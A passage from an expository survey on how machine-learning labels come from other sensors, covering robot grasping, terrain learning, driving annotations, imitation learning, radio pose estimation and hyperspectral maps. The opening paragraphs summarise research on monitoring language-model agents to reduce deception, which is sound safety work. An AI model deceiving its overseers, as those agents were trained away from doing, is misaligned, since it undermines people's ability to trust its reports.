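Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, and penalties larger than anything the agent can gain from the evaluator's errors, honest work is the only stable outcome. An imperfect verifier can also work if the penalties remain large enough and its average error on any case stays below c/2, so that true accusations still score better than false ones.

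They tested the method in role-playing, web search and simulated shopping, using language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Compared with the strongest alternative they tried, it reduced deception by 26.0% in role-playing and raised the rate of honest success by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent.

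The method depends on a complete record that the monitor can understand. For an agent working in text, the commands and their results usually provide this. A robot's record may consist of radar echoes or force readings, and if the monitor cannot tell from them whether a shelf is about to fall, it has no basis for an accusation.

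## Robots and cars labeled by sight, by contact and by other sensors

A list of force readings means little to most people, but software can turn it into a label. A gripper's fingers register a force when they close on an object but not when they miss it, so a robot can try an action, measure the result and build its own training data without anyone judging the scene by eye.

### Grasps that a robot labels itself

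Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, taught a two-armed robot to grasp this way. They objected to the usual method, in which people mark good grasps in photographs. Most objects can be grasped well in many places, so nobody can mark them all, and an unmarked spot may be as good as a marked one. People also think about what an object is for, so they tend to mark the handle of a cup even though a gripper could hold the cup in several other places.

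In Pinto and Gupta's experiment, a person scattered objects on a table and switched the robot on. The robot chose a random point and angle, closed its gripper, lifted it 20 centimeters and used the force reading to record a success or a failure. It made 50,567 attempts in 700 hours. Of the 40,287 random attempts in the training data, 8% succeeded. Pinto and Gupta trained a network on them, used it to choose where the robot should try next, and retrained it on the results. These guided attempts succeeded 38% of the time, and their failures were especially useful because they happened where the network had predicted a good grasp.

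The network predicted with 79.5% accuracy whether attempts to grip new objects would succeed, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule of thumb (gripping across the narrowest side, unless the object is too thin) reached 62.1% at best, and two simpler learning methods reached 69.4% and 73.3%. When the network controlled the robot, 66% of attempts succeeded on new objects and 73% on familiar ones.

All of these learning methods used the robot's own labels, so Pinto and Gupta did not test how much harm the human preference for handles would have done, although that part of the argument is plausible. The force reading rules out a hand that only hovers in front of its object, as the simulated hand did. But it covers a single moment, and some objects slipped out of the gripper after a grasp that had looked successful.

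Researchers have since moved much of this trial and error into simulation, where failed grasps do no damage. Many recent robots also learn from demonstrations by human operators, so what those operators can perceive matters again.

### How a robot labels the ground

Sand can be firm or soft depending on how wet and how compressed it is, and a person looking at a photograph may not be able to tell. Wellhausen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Where Should I Walk?*, put force sensors on the feet of a four-legged robot and used them to label the ground:

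1. An operator steers the robot over varied ground while a camera records the view ahead.
2. Each time a foot lands, its sensor records the forces, and the angles of the leg joints give the foot's position.
3. Software condenses the forces from that step into one number, the ground reaction score.
4. Software works out where the foothold appears in pictures taken from other points on the route, and attaches the score to those pixels.
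5. A network learns to predict the score from the picture. It gets no direct feedback on pixels where no foot has landed.
6. The robot uses the predictions to plan a path.

This is *cross-modal supervision*, training a model on one sensor (here the camera) with labels from another sensor that recorded the same scene. Labels covered between 0.1% and 10.9% of each picture's pixels, but 167 minutes of walking supplied about 86,000 pictures. In tests, the robot chose asphalt over grass and stayed out of a sandpit unless its goal was inside. A planner that used only the shape of the ground led the robot straight through the sand because the sand was flat.

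Later systems replaced the foot sensors with simpler signals. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *BADGR*, let a 17-kilogram wheeled robot drive around more or less at random for 42 hours. Software then marked collisions and bumpy stretches in the recording, mostly using the robot's motion sensor. A network learned to predict from a camera picture and a planned series of steering commands whether the robot would collide or get shaken. In a city setting, this robot reached its goal in all 25 runs, and so did one steered by lidar, an instrument that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. But the learned system gave a smoother ride, with an average bumpiness of 8.7 compared with 13.3 for the lidar system, because it kept to the paved paths without having been told to.

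The difference was larger in tall grass. The lidar system treated the grass as a solid obstacle, and in some runs it turned in place to search for a way out, then stopped without finding one. The learned system had driven through such grass before and kept going.

Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, shortened the training to a few minutes. Their four-legged robot compares the speed it was told to walk with the speed it reaches. If v̄ is the commanded velocity and v the actual one, the error is

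E = ½[(v̄ₓ − vₓ)² + (v̄ᵧ − vᵧ)²],

and the label for that patch of ground is 1/(1 + exp(k(E − E₀))), where k and E₀ are settings for the particular robot. The label is close to 1 where the robot moves as commanded and close to 0 where something holds it back. After an operator had driven it through dirt and grass for two minutes, the robot reached 8 out of 8 goals, some of them deliberately placed behind trees. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) develops this kind of learning further, and its robots needed less effort to complete their paths than with earlier self-labeling methods.

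The grass results are stronger evidence against rules based on shape than against human labelers. A person would recognize the grass in a photograph and might well mark it as passable, but the photograph doesn't show whether a particular robot is heavy and strong enough to push through.

### Human labels and driven paths on the same route

Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, made a more direct comparison. They trained four versions of a small network to find passable ground in pictures. One learned from people's labels, and the other three from recordings of an off-road vehicle, in which software marked the strip the vehicle had driven over. For two of these three, the label also covered ground beyond the strip, either the whole surface it lay on or areas with similar visual features. Each version then steered the same wheeled robot along the same route of about 1.1 kilometers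 on the same day.

| Source of training labels | Overlap with people's labels on a separate benchmark (1 = perfect) | Autonomy rate on the route | Interventions by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.824 | 96.3% | 7 |
| Driven strip, extended to the whole surface | 0.749 | 99.0% | 3 |
| Driven strip, extended to similar areas | 0.418 | 97.7% | 3 |
| Driven strip only | 0.366 | 87.5% | 8 |

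The version trained on people's labels agreed best with other people's labels, but two other versions needed less help on the route, so a developer who chose by that benchmark would not have picked the best one for this trip.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one route on one day, and some interventions happened only because the planner could not see around a sharp turn. Bonilla and colleagues also checked how easy to cross each model rated the path it drove, compared with 100 random alternatives. On that measure, the model trained on human labels ranked between the two that had beaten it. The training sets also differed in size, with about 104,000 frames from the vehicle and 2,952 pictures labeled by people. The driven strips came from an all-terrain vehicle, not from the robot in the test. A bush that one vehicle can crush may stop a smaller one, so labels from contact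 may not hold for another machine.

### Ground that no robot has tried

Labels from contact are *selective labels*, which exist only for the cases that someone chose to test or act on. A robot that has never walked into a pond has no label for ponds. Wellhausen and colleagues marked no terrain as forbidden, because all their footholds came from ground that the robot had been able to cross. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) points out that a robot cannot safely make the attempts that would provide examples of impassable ground.

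Kahn and colleagues make two assumptions: the robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and can measure, and experiencing them, including collisions, must be acceptable. The second assumption is reasonable for a light robot among bushes. Near buildings, however, they did not want to damage property, so they used lidar to label a "collision" whenever the robot came close to an obstacle, without requiring contact.

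Another way to fill the gap is to assume that unvisited ground is impassable. Mattamala and colleagues do this cautiously. For an unvisited area, their training penalty is

(1 − c) × (predicted score − 0)²,

where c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the area resembles ground that the robot has already walked on. The network learns to avoid trees because they look nothing like the path. An unvisited area that looks just like the path gets no penalty, so the network can rate it as highly as the path itself. This is useful for a fresh stretch of gravel and risky for anything that only looks like gravel. In a park, with less cautious settings, the robot headed for muddy patches that it had taken for the footpath, and a person had to steer it back.

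The weakest version in Bonilla and colleagues' trial erred in the other direction. Its training examples of impassable ground came from outside the driven strip and could include ground the vehicle would have crossed without trouble.

*SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing examples artificially. An image generator adds obstacles such as rocks, logs and tree stumps to 20% of the training pictures, and the software labels them as impassable. On 900 off-road pictures labeled by people, this reduced the share of impassable ground that two existing methods wrongly classified as passable, from 10.0% to 8.7% for one and from 9.7% to 8.3% for the other. In *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), a person instead compares a few places in a picture whenever the robot needs it and says which is easier to cross.

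Both methods again rely on people judging by eye, because someone has to decide which objects to paint in, and nobody will think of a hazard that looks harmless. Simulation is another way to avoid damage. *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) uses a model trained in simulation to infer friction and stiffness from contact, then labels images with the results. The accuracy of those labels depends on how closely the simulated ground behaves like real ground.

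### Checking what the robot measured

A robot's sensors may measure the wrong thing even on ground it has walked on. The ground reaction score measures the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the foot forces, 37.5% on average. It differed between asphalt, grass and sand, but it isn't defined in terms of slipping or falling. *STATE-NAV* (2025) raises a similar concern about two-legged robots, for which nobody had validated such signals as a measure of the risk of falling.

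Fortin, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *TACOS*, checked several of these signals against video. They walked a four-legged robot over a partly carpeted ice rink, a pile of logs and a slippery 45-degree slope, with two cameras pointed at its feet. Two people went through the video frame by frame and judged 1,716 footholds. They found 275 unstable ones and graded the severity of each as low, medium or high by how far the foot had moved.

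Fortin and colleagues then propose a score of their own. A foot that supports the robot should stay where it is. Software uses the record of the robot's movement to estimate one fixed position for the foot during each step. At each moment, it compares that position with the one implied by the angles of the leg joints. The score for the step is the largest gap divided by 8 centimeters:

score = max |estimated position − measured position| / 8 cm.

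Each signal was tested on whether it could correctly rank three unstable footholds by severity, one from each of the three grades. A random ranking would be correct one time in six, or 0.167. The ground reaction score, refitted to these recordings, reached 0.333, the best earlier method 0.700, and the new score 0.893.

The test favors scores based on movement, because the people had graded severity by movement. A force score might better predict how much energy the robot uses on a surface. But the scores ranked in the same order in a second experiment on different recordings, where networks predicted each score from pictures of the ground ahead. On unseen routes, predictions of the new score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the measured values, while the network for the ground reaction score did little better than chance. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the network also received the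 scores of the robot's recent steps, so the pictures alone lacked some useful information.

In this study, people judging by eye provided the reference standard. It was a good one for this purpose because they could see the foot slide, whereas someone labeling a photograph of the ground has to guess what will happen when a foot lands there.

The robot also walked a 50-meter forest route twice, once with a map based on shape and once with the learned map. The shape-based map showed a mudhole as smooth ground and soft vegetation as a barrier. The learned map showed both correctly, though this was a single demonstration.

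### Boxes around cars and pedestrians

Self-driving cars can't learn from collisions with pedestrians, so their developers rely heavily on labels drawn by people. The developers record short scenes with lidar and cameras and send them to specialized companies, where workers see the lidar data as a cloud of points and draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle and person.

Labelers who work only from lidar and camera images draw no box around an object that appears in neither, even if another sensor has detected it. Radar, for example, can detect a car hidden behind a truck because some of the signal passes under the truck. If a model correctly reports that car, the detection is counted as a false alarm.

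Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Labelers may know where a hidden car is because they saw it a moment earlier. But the nuScenes benchmark removes labeled objects before scoring if neither lidar nor radar returned any points from them, because nobody can be sure they were visible. It doesn't apply this filter to the model's predictions, so a model may lose points for keeping track of a pedestrian behind a van, as a careful driver would.

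Labelers also miss objects that are in plain view. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, checked data that leading labeling companies had annotated. They searched 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft and found errors in 32. Some of the missed vehicles were moving and within 20 meters of the car. In one 15-second scene from their own organization's data, an exhaustive check found 24 objects that the labelers had missed completely.

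Because checking every scene by hand is too expensive, they built a program that suggests where to look. A model first draws its own boxes in the lidar data. The program links boxes that overlap from one frame to the next and keeps the objects for which no person drew a box. It then rates how plausible each one is, given the usual sizes and speeds of such objects. Suppose the model detects an unlabeled truck in two frames, with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 for its size and 0.21 for its speed. The truck's score is the average of the logarithms,

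(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 ≈ −1.17,

and people check the objects with the highest scores first.

The program found 18 of the 24 missed objects. In the Lyft data, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for the better version of an earlier method based on handwritten rules. It also found a motorcycle that was close to the car but hidden by other vehicles for all but a fraction of a second. The labelers and the organization's own auditors had both missed it.

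Most of these errors look like lapses of attention. The motorcycle is closer to a systematic error, since everyone had the same brief glimpse of it. The program could find it because the lidar had recorded it and the model had been trained on labels of other, more visible motorcycles. The program can't find an object that the lidar didn't record, or a kind of object that labelers never label. The 24 misses come from a single scene, so they don't give an error rate for driving data in general.

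### Demonstrations by someone who perceives something else

People also teach robots by showing them what to do. In *imitation learning*, an operator performs a task, often by remote control, and a network learns to produce the operator's actions from the robot's sensor record. Each action is a label that depends on what the operator perceived.

Suppose an operator watches a video feed while controlling a robot that is plugging in a cable. She can't feel the plug jam, so she keeps pushing until she sees it bend. The force sensor in the robot's wrist registers the jam immediately. But her actions don't depend on the force, so a network trained to copy her learns to ignore that reading, and the robot bends plugs too. More demonstrations of this kind would not help, but a controller that pushes back against her hand might, because her actions would then reflect the force.

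A different problem arises when the operator knows more than the robot. Imagine that she teaches it to lift cartons that all look alike. Half are full and need a grip of 30 newtons. The others are empty, need 10 newtons and collapse under 20. She has the packing list and always grips correctly. The robot has only its camera, so it receives two different labels for the same picture. A network that minimizes the squared error learns their average:

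0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 newtons.

The robot then drops the full cartons and crushes the empty ones, so it fails every time, even though the person it learned from never failed. If the network instead chose one of her two grips at random, it would be right half the time.

A wrist sensor would let the robot measure the weight as it lifts, but copying the operator may still fail. In the recordings, the operator starts with the right grip and keeps it, so her last grip predicts her next one perfectly. A network can learn to repeat the last grip without using the weight, so a robot that starts with the wrong grip will keep it.

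*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner can match the expert's average performance in the long run if it acts for itself during training and takes its whole history into account. The history must also eventually reveal the hidden information, and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes. Methods that only copy recordings perform poorly under the same conditions. In the example, the robot would lift a full carton too loosely, feel it slip and learn from the operator to tighten its grip. It could not recover this way if an empty carton collapsed at the first touch.

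Sometimes the learner doesn't need the missing information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears other cars' horns, while the learner has only video. If the video shows whatever made the other drivers honk, the learner may still be able to drive as well as that driver. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a general test for a single decision. Developers draw a diagram of which factors influence which, and mark those that the learner can observe. The test determines from the diagram whether demonstrations are enough for the learner to match the expert. When the diagram doesn't guarantee this, the specific data in the demonstrations can sometimes still make imitation possible. The difficulty in practice is drawing the right diagram, since a developer may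 not know what an operator was reacting to.

Recorded actions can also reflect disturbances that even the expert did not perceive. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these disturbances from the expert's extra knowledge, because a learner should recover the knowledge and ignore the disturbances. In a small simulated task, methods that treated the two alike failed to imitate the expert. Disturbances far apart in time are often unrelated, so the proposed method uses earlier observations to help separate the expert's intended action from the effect of the disturbance.

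Hidden information is most harmful when conditions change after the demonstrations. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that such a change can make the recordings useless for imitation. Suppose 90% of the cartons in the recordings were full, and the robot learned always to grip with 30 newtons. It would handle 90% of cartons correctly in the old warehouse. In a new warehouse where 90% are empty, it would crush the empty ones, and its camera images would look the same as before.

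## Human poses read from radio signals and labeled by a camera

Radio echoes from a person don't look like a person, so workers can't label them by eye the way they can draw a box around a car in a lidar recording. In *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues took the labels from a camera instead. Their system, RF-Pose, learned to locate people's heads, elbows, knees and other joints from radio echoes alone, even when the people were behind a wall that blocked the camera's view.

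### What the radio records

RF-Pose sends out a radio signal about a thousand times weaker than Wi-Fi. It uses similar frequencies, which pass through many walls. The frequency rises steadily during each pulse, so the gap between the outgoing frequency and the echo's frequency shows how far the echo has traveled. A horizontal and a vertical row of antennas measure the direction the echo came from. Software turns the echoes into two maps 30 times a second, one parallel to the floor and one upright.

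These maps are too coarse for anyone to mark an elbow on them. The radio can separate distances about 10 centimeters apart, but directions only to within 15 degrees, which is almost 80 centimeters at a range of 3 meters. Parts of the body are also missing because the body reflects the signal like a mirror, since the wavelength of about 5 centimeters is much larger than the roughness of skin or clothing. If a forearm is tilted away from the antennas, its echo misses them and the arm fades from the map until the person moves. The network therefore receives 3.3 seconds of maps at a time and works out a pose for each moment.

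### How the camera supplied the labels

Zhao and colleagues attached a webcam to the radio and recorded with both at once, with an average timing error of 7 milliseconds. For each picture, OpenPose, an existing vision model, produced a *confidence map* for each of 14 points on the body. The map gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the point is to be there. The radio network (the "student") learned to produce the same maps as OpenPose (the "teacher").

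If *I* is a picture and *R* the radio record from the same moment, training makes the student's maps S(R) as close as possible to the teacher's maps T(I). It minimizes the sum over all pairs of

L = −Σ [T log S + (1 − T) log(1 − S)],

where Σ runs over every pixel and every body point. (The paper prints the formula with T and S exchanged, apparently by mistake.) The loss is high wherever one network is confident and the other is not.

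The student can give only one answer for each radio record. With enough data, the answer that minimizes the loss is the average of the teacher's maps for that record:

S(R) = average of T(I) over the pictures that occur with R.

Suppose OpenPose misses a wrist in one picture out of ten because of glare. Glare doesn't affect the radio signal, so the student learns a confidence of about 0.9 and still marks the wrist. But if OpenPose misplaces the hips whenever someone sits down, the student learns the mistake, because the radio signal differs when a person is sitting. In general, whether a model can outdo its labels depends on whether their errors can be predicted from its input.

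A more accurate teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis* (2022) proposes that a student using a different sensor benefits only from the evidence that both sensors record. In its experiments, the teacher's accuracy poorly predicted how much the student improved. Under this hypothesis, a radio network would gain little more from a vision model that had improved by making better use of color.

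### The test behind the wall

The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places around their campus, including offices, cafeterias, stairs and corridors. They trained the student on 70% of the recordings in which the camera could see the people. They tested it on the other 30%, which came from different places, and on recordings made through walls. The training data included no through-wall examples.

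The webcam could not film people behind a wall, so the researchers built a movable set of eight more cameras to record their poses. Annotators marked the joints in all eight views. Software then combined the marks into a three-dimensional pose and projected it into the webcam's view. For visible scenes, the annotators marked the webcam's pictures directly. Each test used 1,000 examples.

The scores are *average precision*, which drops when a system misses people or reports people who aren't there. A predicted skeleton counts as correct if its similarity to the marked one reaches a threshold. The loose threshold is 0.5 and the strict one is 0.75. The overall score averages the scores at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

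| | Overall | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Pose, visible scenes | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| OpenPose, visible scenes | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| RF-Pose, through walls | 58.1 | 85.0 | 66.1 |

OpenPose has no score for the last test because it fails completely when a wall blocks the view. RF-Pose lost only 4.3 points overall, but the through-wall scenes had at most 3 people, compared with up to 14 in the main dataset.

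### Why the student beat its teacher

At the loose threshold, RF-Pose scored 93.3 and OpenPose 77.8. This difference could be detected only because people had marked the test pictures by hand, since OpenPose would have scored perfectly by definition if its own labels had been the reference.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to false alarms by OpenPose, which sometimes draws a skeleton on a poster of a person or on a reflection in a window. A wall with a poster looks much the same in radio signals as a bare wall, where OpenPose usually detects nobody, so these mistakes average out in training.

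The scores fit this explanation. The loose threshold accepts joints that are slightly out of place, and switching to it from the strict one raises RF-Pose's score by 22.6 points but OpenPose's by only 5.2. Most of OpenPose's remaining errors must therefore be more serious, such as invented people, missed people or badly wrong poses. The scores don't separate these errors, and furniture that hides part of a body from the camera could cause some of them. Radio signals can pass through many such obstacles, which is a separate advantage from averaging out bad labels.

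RF-Pose also used 3.3 seconds of signal, while OpenPose judged each picture alone. The researchers attribute RF-Pose's better performance at locating heads, necks and hips to this difference. It was worse at locating wrists (51.9 against 61.5) and ankles (54.7 against 68.3), which return weaker echoes. When the researchers shortened its input to 0.2 seconds, its overall score fell from 62.4 to 30.8. Poor lighting can't explain the result of the comparison with OpenPose because they had left out badly lit pictures. A vision model that also used several seconds of video would have made the comparison fairer, and a separate score for scenes without posters or reflections would show how much the false alarms affected the scores.

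### What a wall changes

Training in open rooms carries over to people behind walls only because a wall weakens the radio echoes but mostly preserves their pattern, and because the network applies the same filters at every position on the map. Those shared filters let it recognize a person in a spot where it has never had a labeled example.

Later work on recognizing activities through walls suggests how far this holds. In simulations with an uneven wall, *Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Micro-Doppler Signature Representation Method* (2024) found that the wall distorted the strength of the echoes but not the frequency traces left by moving limbs. *Generalization Theory for Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested models on walls absent from their training data. With the best type of input, accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 87.5% and generally fell as the walls became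 harder to penetrate. Metal is worse still, and RF-Pose failed when a metal cabinet stood in the way. It also failed in crowds, because its maps were too coarse to separate people standing close together. Human bodies block these frequencies too, so one person can hide another.

The eight cameras were needed to tell whether a skeleton behind the wall was accurate or merely looked natural. In another test, which didn't depend on marked joints, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to identify 100 people from about two seconds of their walking skeletons. It was right 83.4% of the time in visible scenes and 84.4% through a wall. The skeletons evidently preserve how someone moves, but they could do that even if every joint were slightly misplaced. A follow-up by the same group, *RF-based 3D skeletons* (Zhao, 2018), measured the position error directly and found it was 4.0 to 4.9 centimeters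 along each axis, including in new places.

### Errors that come with the camera's labels

Dao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WiFlow*, used OpenPose to label 360,000 samples of Wi-Fi signals from five people. Because Wi-Fi signals might clearly capture a joint hidden from the camera, they did not give less weight to labels with low OpenPose confidence scores. When OpenPose failed to detect a joint, they estimated its missing positions along a straight line between its last known position and its next one.

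If someone scratches their back for a second, the camera loses sight of the hand, and the filled-in label shows it moving smoothly from where it disappeared to where it reappeared. If the Wi-Fi model correctly detects the scratching, its answer counts as an error. WiFlow placed 97.25% of joints close enough to their labels, or 87.26% for people who were not in its training data. OpenpPose supplied the labels for these tests too, so the scores measure agreement with the camera, even where the camera was wrong.

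Camera labels can cause problems even when they are accurate. A Wi-Fi signal depends on where the transmitter and receivers stand, while the camera's label gives only the position of the body in the room. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting*, argue that models trained this way memorize the arrangement of the devices. The average joint error of two existing systems rose from 157 and 221 millimeters with a familiar arrangement to 583 and 649 millimeters with a new one. Their own model also receives the positions of the devices, which a user can measure with two printed checkerboards and a few photos. Its error rose only from 137 to 170 millimeters. RF-Pose avoided much of this problem because its radio and camera formed a single unit, so the relation between signal and label stayed the same wherever the researchers moved the unit.

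To avoid the camera's mistakes, some researchers take their labels from a motion-capture system that tracks reflective markers on the body. *M4Human* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 people performing 50 kinds of action. All seven earlier datasets it surveys for estimating skeletons from radar took their labels from cameras. Labels from markers made it possible to compare radar and cameras without favoring either. For people not in the training data, the average joint error was 120 millimeters with radar and 128 with a color camera. For actions not in the training data, it was 122 with radar and 111 with the camera. Radar was better at locating the person in the room, while the camera was better at estimating joint angles.

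Labels from a second vision model would be a weaker check. *Zero to Hero* (2026), which estimates the positions of objects in pictures, tried replacement labels from a different set of models. It cautions that the replacement labels are still not independent of the originals, because both rely on the same kind of geometric refinement and verification. The labeling software also keeps only the cases that pass its checks, and these may be the easier ones.

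### Echoes generated from known poses

Collecting paired recordings takes a lot of work, and a new radar usually needs new ones. Public datasets, on the other hand, contain huge numbers of human poses without any radio signals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MIMORPHEUS*, reverse the usual direction by generating the echoes from the poses:

1. They record 180,420 pairs of radar echoes and poses, with a vision model estimating the poses from a camera.
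2. One network learns to compress the echoes, and another learns to match poses with compressed echoes.
3. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into an echo that fits a given pose.
4. The generator then produces several different echoes for each pose, and the pose serves as their label.

The researchers added generated echoes to the training data of four pose estimators and tested them on measured echoes. Errors fell by between 6.8% and 11.2%, for example from 41.2 to 36.6 millimeters. In another experiment, an estimator trained only on echoes generated for a public collection of dance poses had an error of 35.8 millimeters on measured echoes.

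These gains came with extra measured data. The estimators trained without generated echoes learned from about 66,000 measured pairs in a second dataset. The generator had learned from the 180,420 pairs in the first, so its echoes carried information that those estimators never received. Training an estimator directly on both datasets would show how much generating echoes adds beyond the extra data.

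When Zhang and colleagues skipped the preliminary matching of poses and echoes, training with the generated data made all four estimators much less accurate than training without it, with errors of 92.7 to 112.5 millimeters. Testing on measured echoes revealed this problem, which a test on generated echoes might have missed because an estimator can learn the quirks of a faulty generator and then do well on more of its echoes.

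Even a test on measured echoes can't reveal an error in the camera's poses if the same camera model labels the test. Suppose the model always places wrists 3 centimeters too low. It labels a wrist at a height of 100 centimeters as 97, so the generator learns to produce the echo of a wrist at 100 when given a pose with the wrist at 97. It does this even when the pose is accurate, so giving it better poses from public datasets would not remove the error. An estimator trained on these poses and generated echoes learns to report wrists 3 centimeters too low, and its answers match the test labels. Measuring wrist positions with markers would reveal the error.

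A physical simulator doesn't learn this kind of error, because it calculates the echo from the body's shape and position, but the calculated echo may differ from a real one. For example, *Expanding mmWave Datasets for Human Pose Estimation with Unlabeled Data and LiDAR* (2026), which converts lidar recordings into radar data, shows that still joints have no radar points near them. A conversion that kept the lidar points near still joints would train a model to rely on evidence that a real radar doesn't provide.

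For *mmSimPrior*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated radar echoes from a large collection of motion-capture recordings. Simulators can't fully reproduce a particular radar's quirks or signals that bounce off several surfaces, so the researchers randomly varied the simulated echoes, adding blur and ghost images. In one hall, a model trained only on these echoes had an average joint error of 129 millimeters. Further training on 24 real recordings from the hall reduced the error to 76 millimeters. Training on the same 24 recordings without simulated data gave an error of 130 millimeters.

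## Hyperspectral images labeled from color pictures, field maps and tissue samples

A hyperspectral camera records the brightness of light in tens to hundreds of narrow wavelength bands at every pixel. Software can display the image as an ordinary color picture, which people can label by eye as they can't with radar echoes, but the picture leaves out most of the recorded spectrum.

### Same color, different spectrum

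Suppose the red channel shows the average brightness between 600 and 700 nanometers. One material reflects 40% of the light across that range. Another reflects 20% in the lower half and 60% in the upper half. Both average 40%, so if they also match in green and blue, they look identical on the screen. A camera with bands 5 nanometers wide records a difference in all 20 bands.

A spectrum can also come from several materials at once. In a much-used aerial image of farmland in Indiana, called Indian Pines, each pixel covers about 20 by 20 meters. The University of the Basque Country's *Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Scenes*, a page that distributes the data, notes that the young corn and soybeans covered less than 5% of the ground. Researchers often describe such a pixel with a linear mixing model:

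x = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + ε

Here *x* is the measured spectrum, each *e* is the spectrum of one pure material, each *a* is that material's share of the pixel, and ε is noise. The shares add up to 1. If soil reflects 30% of the light at some wavelength and corn reflects 50%, a pixel with 5% corn reflects

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 30% = 31%,

which is one point more than bare soil. "Corn" is the right label for someone asking what the farmer planted, and "soil" is right for someone asking what covers the ground. A list of shares could answer both questions, but a single class name can't.

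### What a field map leaves out

An airborne instrument recorded the Indian Pines image on June 12, 1992. The image's reference map assigns about half of the 21,025 pixels to 16 classes, such as corn on unplowed soil. Purdue University's *Hyperspectral Images* provides the recording with field notes and photos. People took the notes in the fields, so the notes are ground truth in the older sense of evidence that did not come from the sensor.

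*Learning or assessment of classification algorithms relying on biased ground truth data* (Chehdi and Cariou, 2019) compares the map with this 70-page record. The map shows one field as uniform soybeans, but a photo taken from its northern end shows brown strips, probably bare soil, that match lines in the hyperspectral image. For another field, the notes describe strong variation that the map omits. The people on the ground had noticed this variation, but it was lost when someone reduced their notes to one class for the whole field.

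Chehdi and Cariou also measured how far the spectra in each class lie from the class average. For corn on unplowed soil, the average distance was about 4.5 times that of mowed pasture, the most uniform class. They conclude that the scene contains more than 16 classes. They name moisture as one likely cause of the variation, and since the same crop can grow on wet and dry soil, varied spectra don't prove that a label is wrong. A map made for counting acres of soybeans can leave out such differences. But when researchers use that map to score classification methods, a method that correctly separates a bare strip from the crop around it gets a lower score.

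Software for cleaning up labels is usually designed for a different kind of error. *Hyperspectral Image Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2018) tests a correction method on Indian Pines and two other scenes by flipping each training label to another class with a set probability, such as 10% or 50%. Even at 50%, the correct label is easy to find in a large group of similar pixels, because half of them still have it, and each of the other 15 labels appears on only about 3% if the errors are spread evenly. But in a bare strip mapped as soybeans, every pixel has the same wrong label, so comparing neighboring pixels confirms the error. The test would not expose this failure, because it treats the original map as correct.

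### Training pixels beside test pixels

Most studies of these scenes pick training pixels at random and test on other pixels of the same image. Two papers from 2026 reported accuracies above 99% on Salinas, a scene of farmland in California, after training on at most 1% of its labeled pixels. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) split Salinas at random and found that 47.69% of the test pixels touched a training pixel. Neighboring pixels in the same field are nearly identical, so such a test mostly measures whether a model can recognize near-copies of its training pixels.

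They compared the random split with one that kept a buffer between training and test areas. They scored the methods by Macro-F1, which accounts for both missed pixels and false alarms, is averaged over the classes, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The score of a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training spectrum fell from 0.929 to 0.819, even though the method doesn't use location. With equal amounts of training data under both splits, the scores of ten tuned models fell by 0.147 on average. A network that ranked third under the random split ranked eighth under the buffered one.

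The effect can be larger for networks that also receive a square patch of surrounding pixels, because training and test patches then overlap. In *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, Alkhatib (2026) tested six models on a scene of the University of Pavia in Italy. With random sampling, a convolutional network reached 96.17% accuracy and a support vector machine, an older method, 62.15%. When the training and test areas were further apart, the network reached 55.20% and the support vector machine 51.25%. The network's lead shrank from 34 points to 4, less than the variation in its results between runs. Overlap may not explain the whole drop, since training pixels from a few areas probably also show less of the variety within each class.

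Separating the areas can't expose errors in the map itself, though. All ten of Faghih and colleagues' models misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five training runs, mostly by confusing two classes that the dataset's key lists as untrained grapes and untrained vineyard. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes have ambiguous spectra. But an error in the map would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing models that were all trained on that map.

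### Tissue under the camera and under the microscope

Surgeons who remove a tumor need to know whether the removed tissue has cancer at its edge. Cancer is present there in up to 36% of breast-conserving operations, and laboratory results can take three to five days. A hyperspectral camera could image the tissue within minutes, but a model that interprets the image needs labeled examples.

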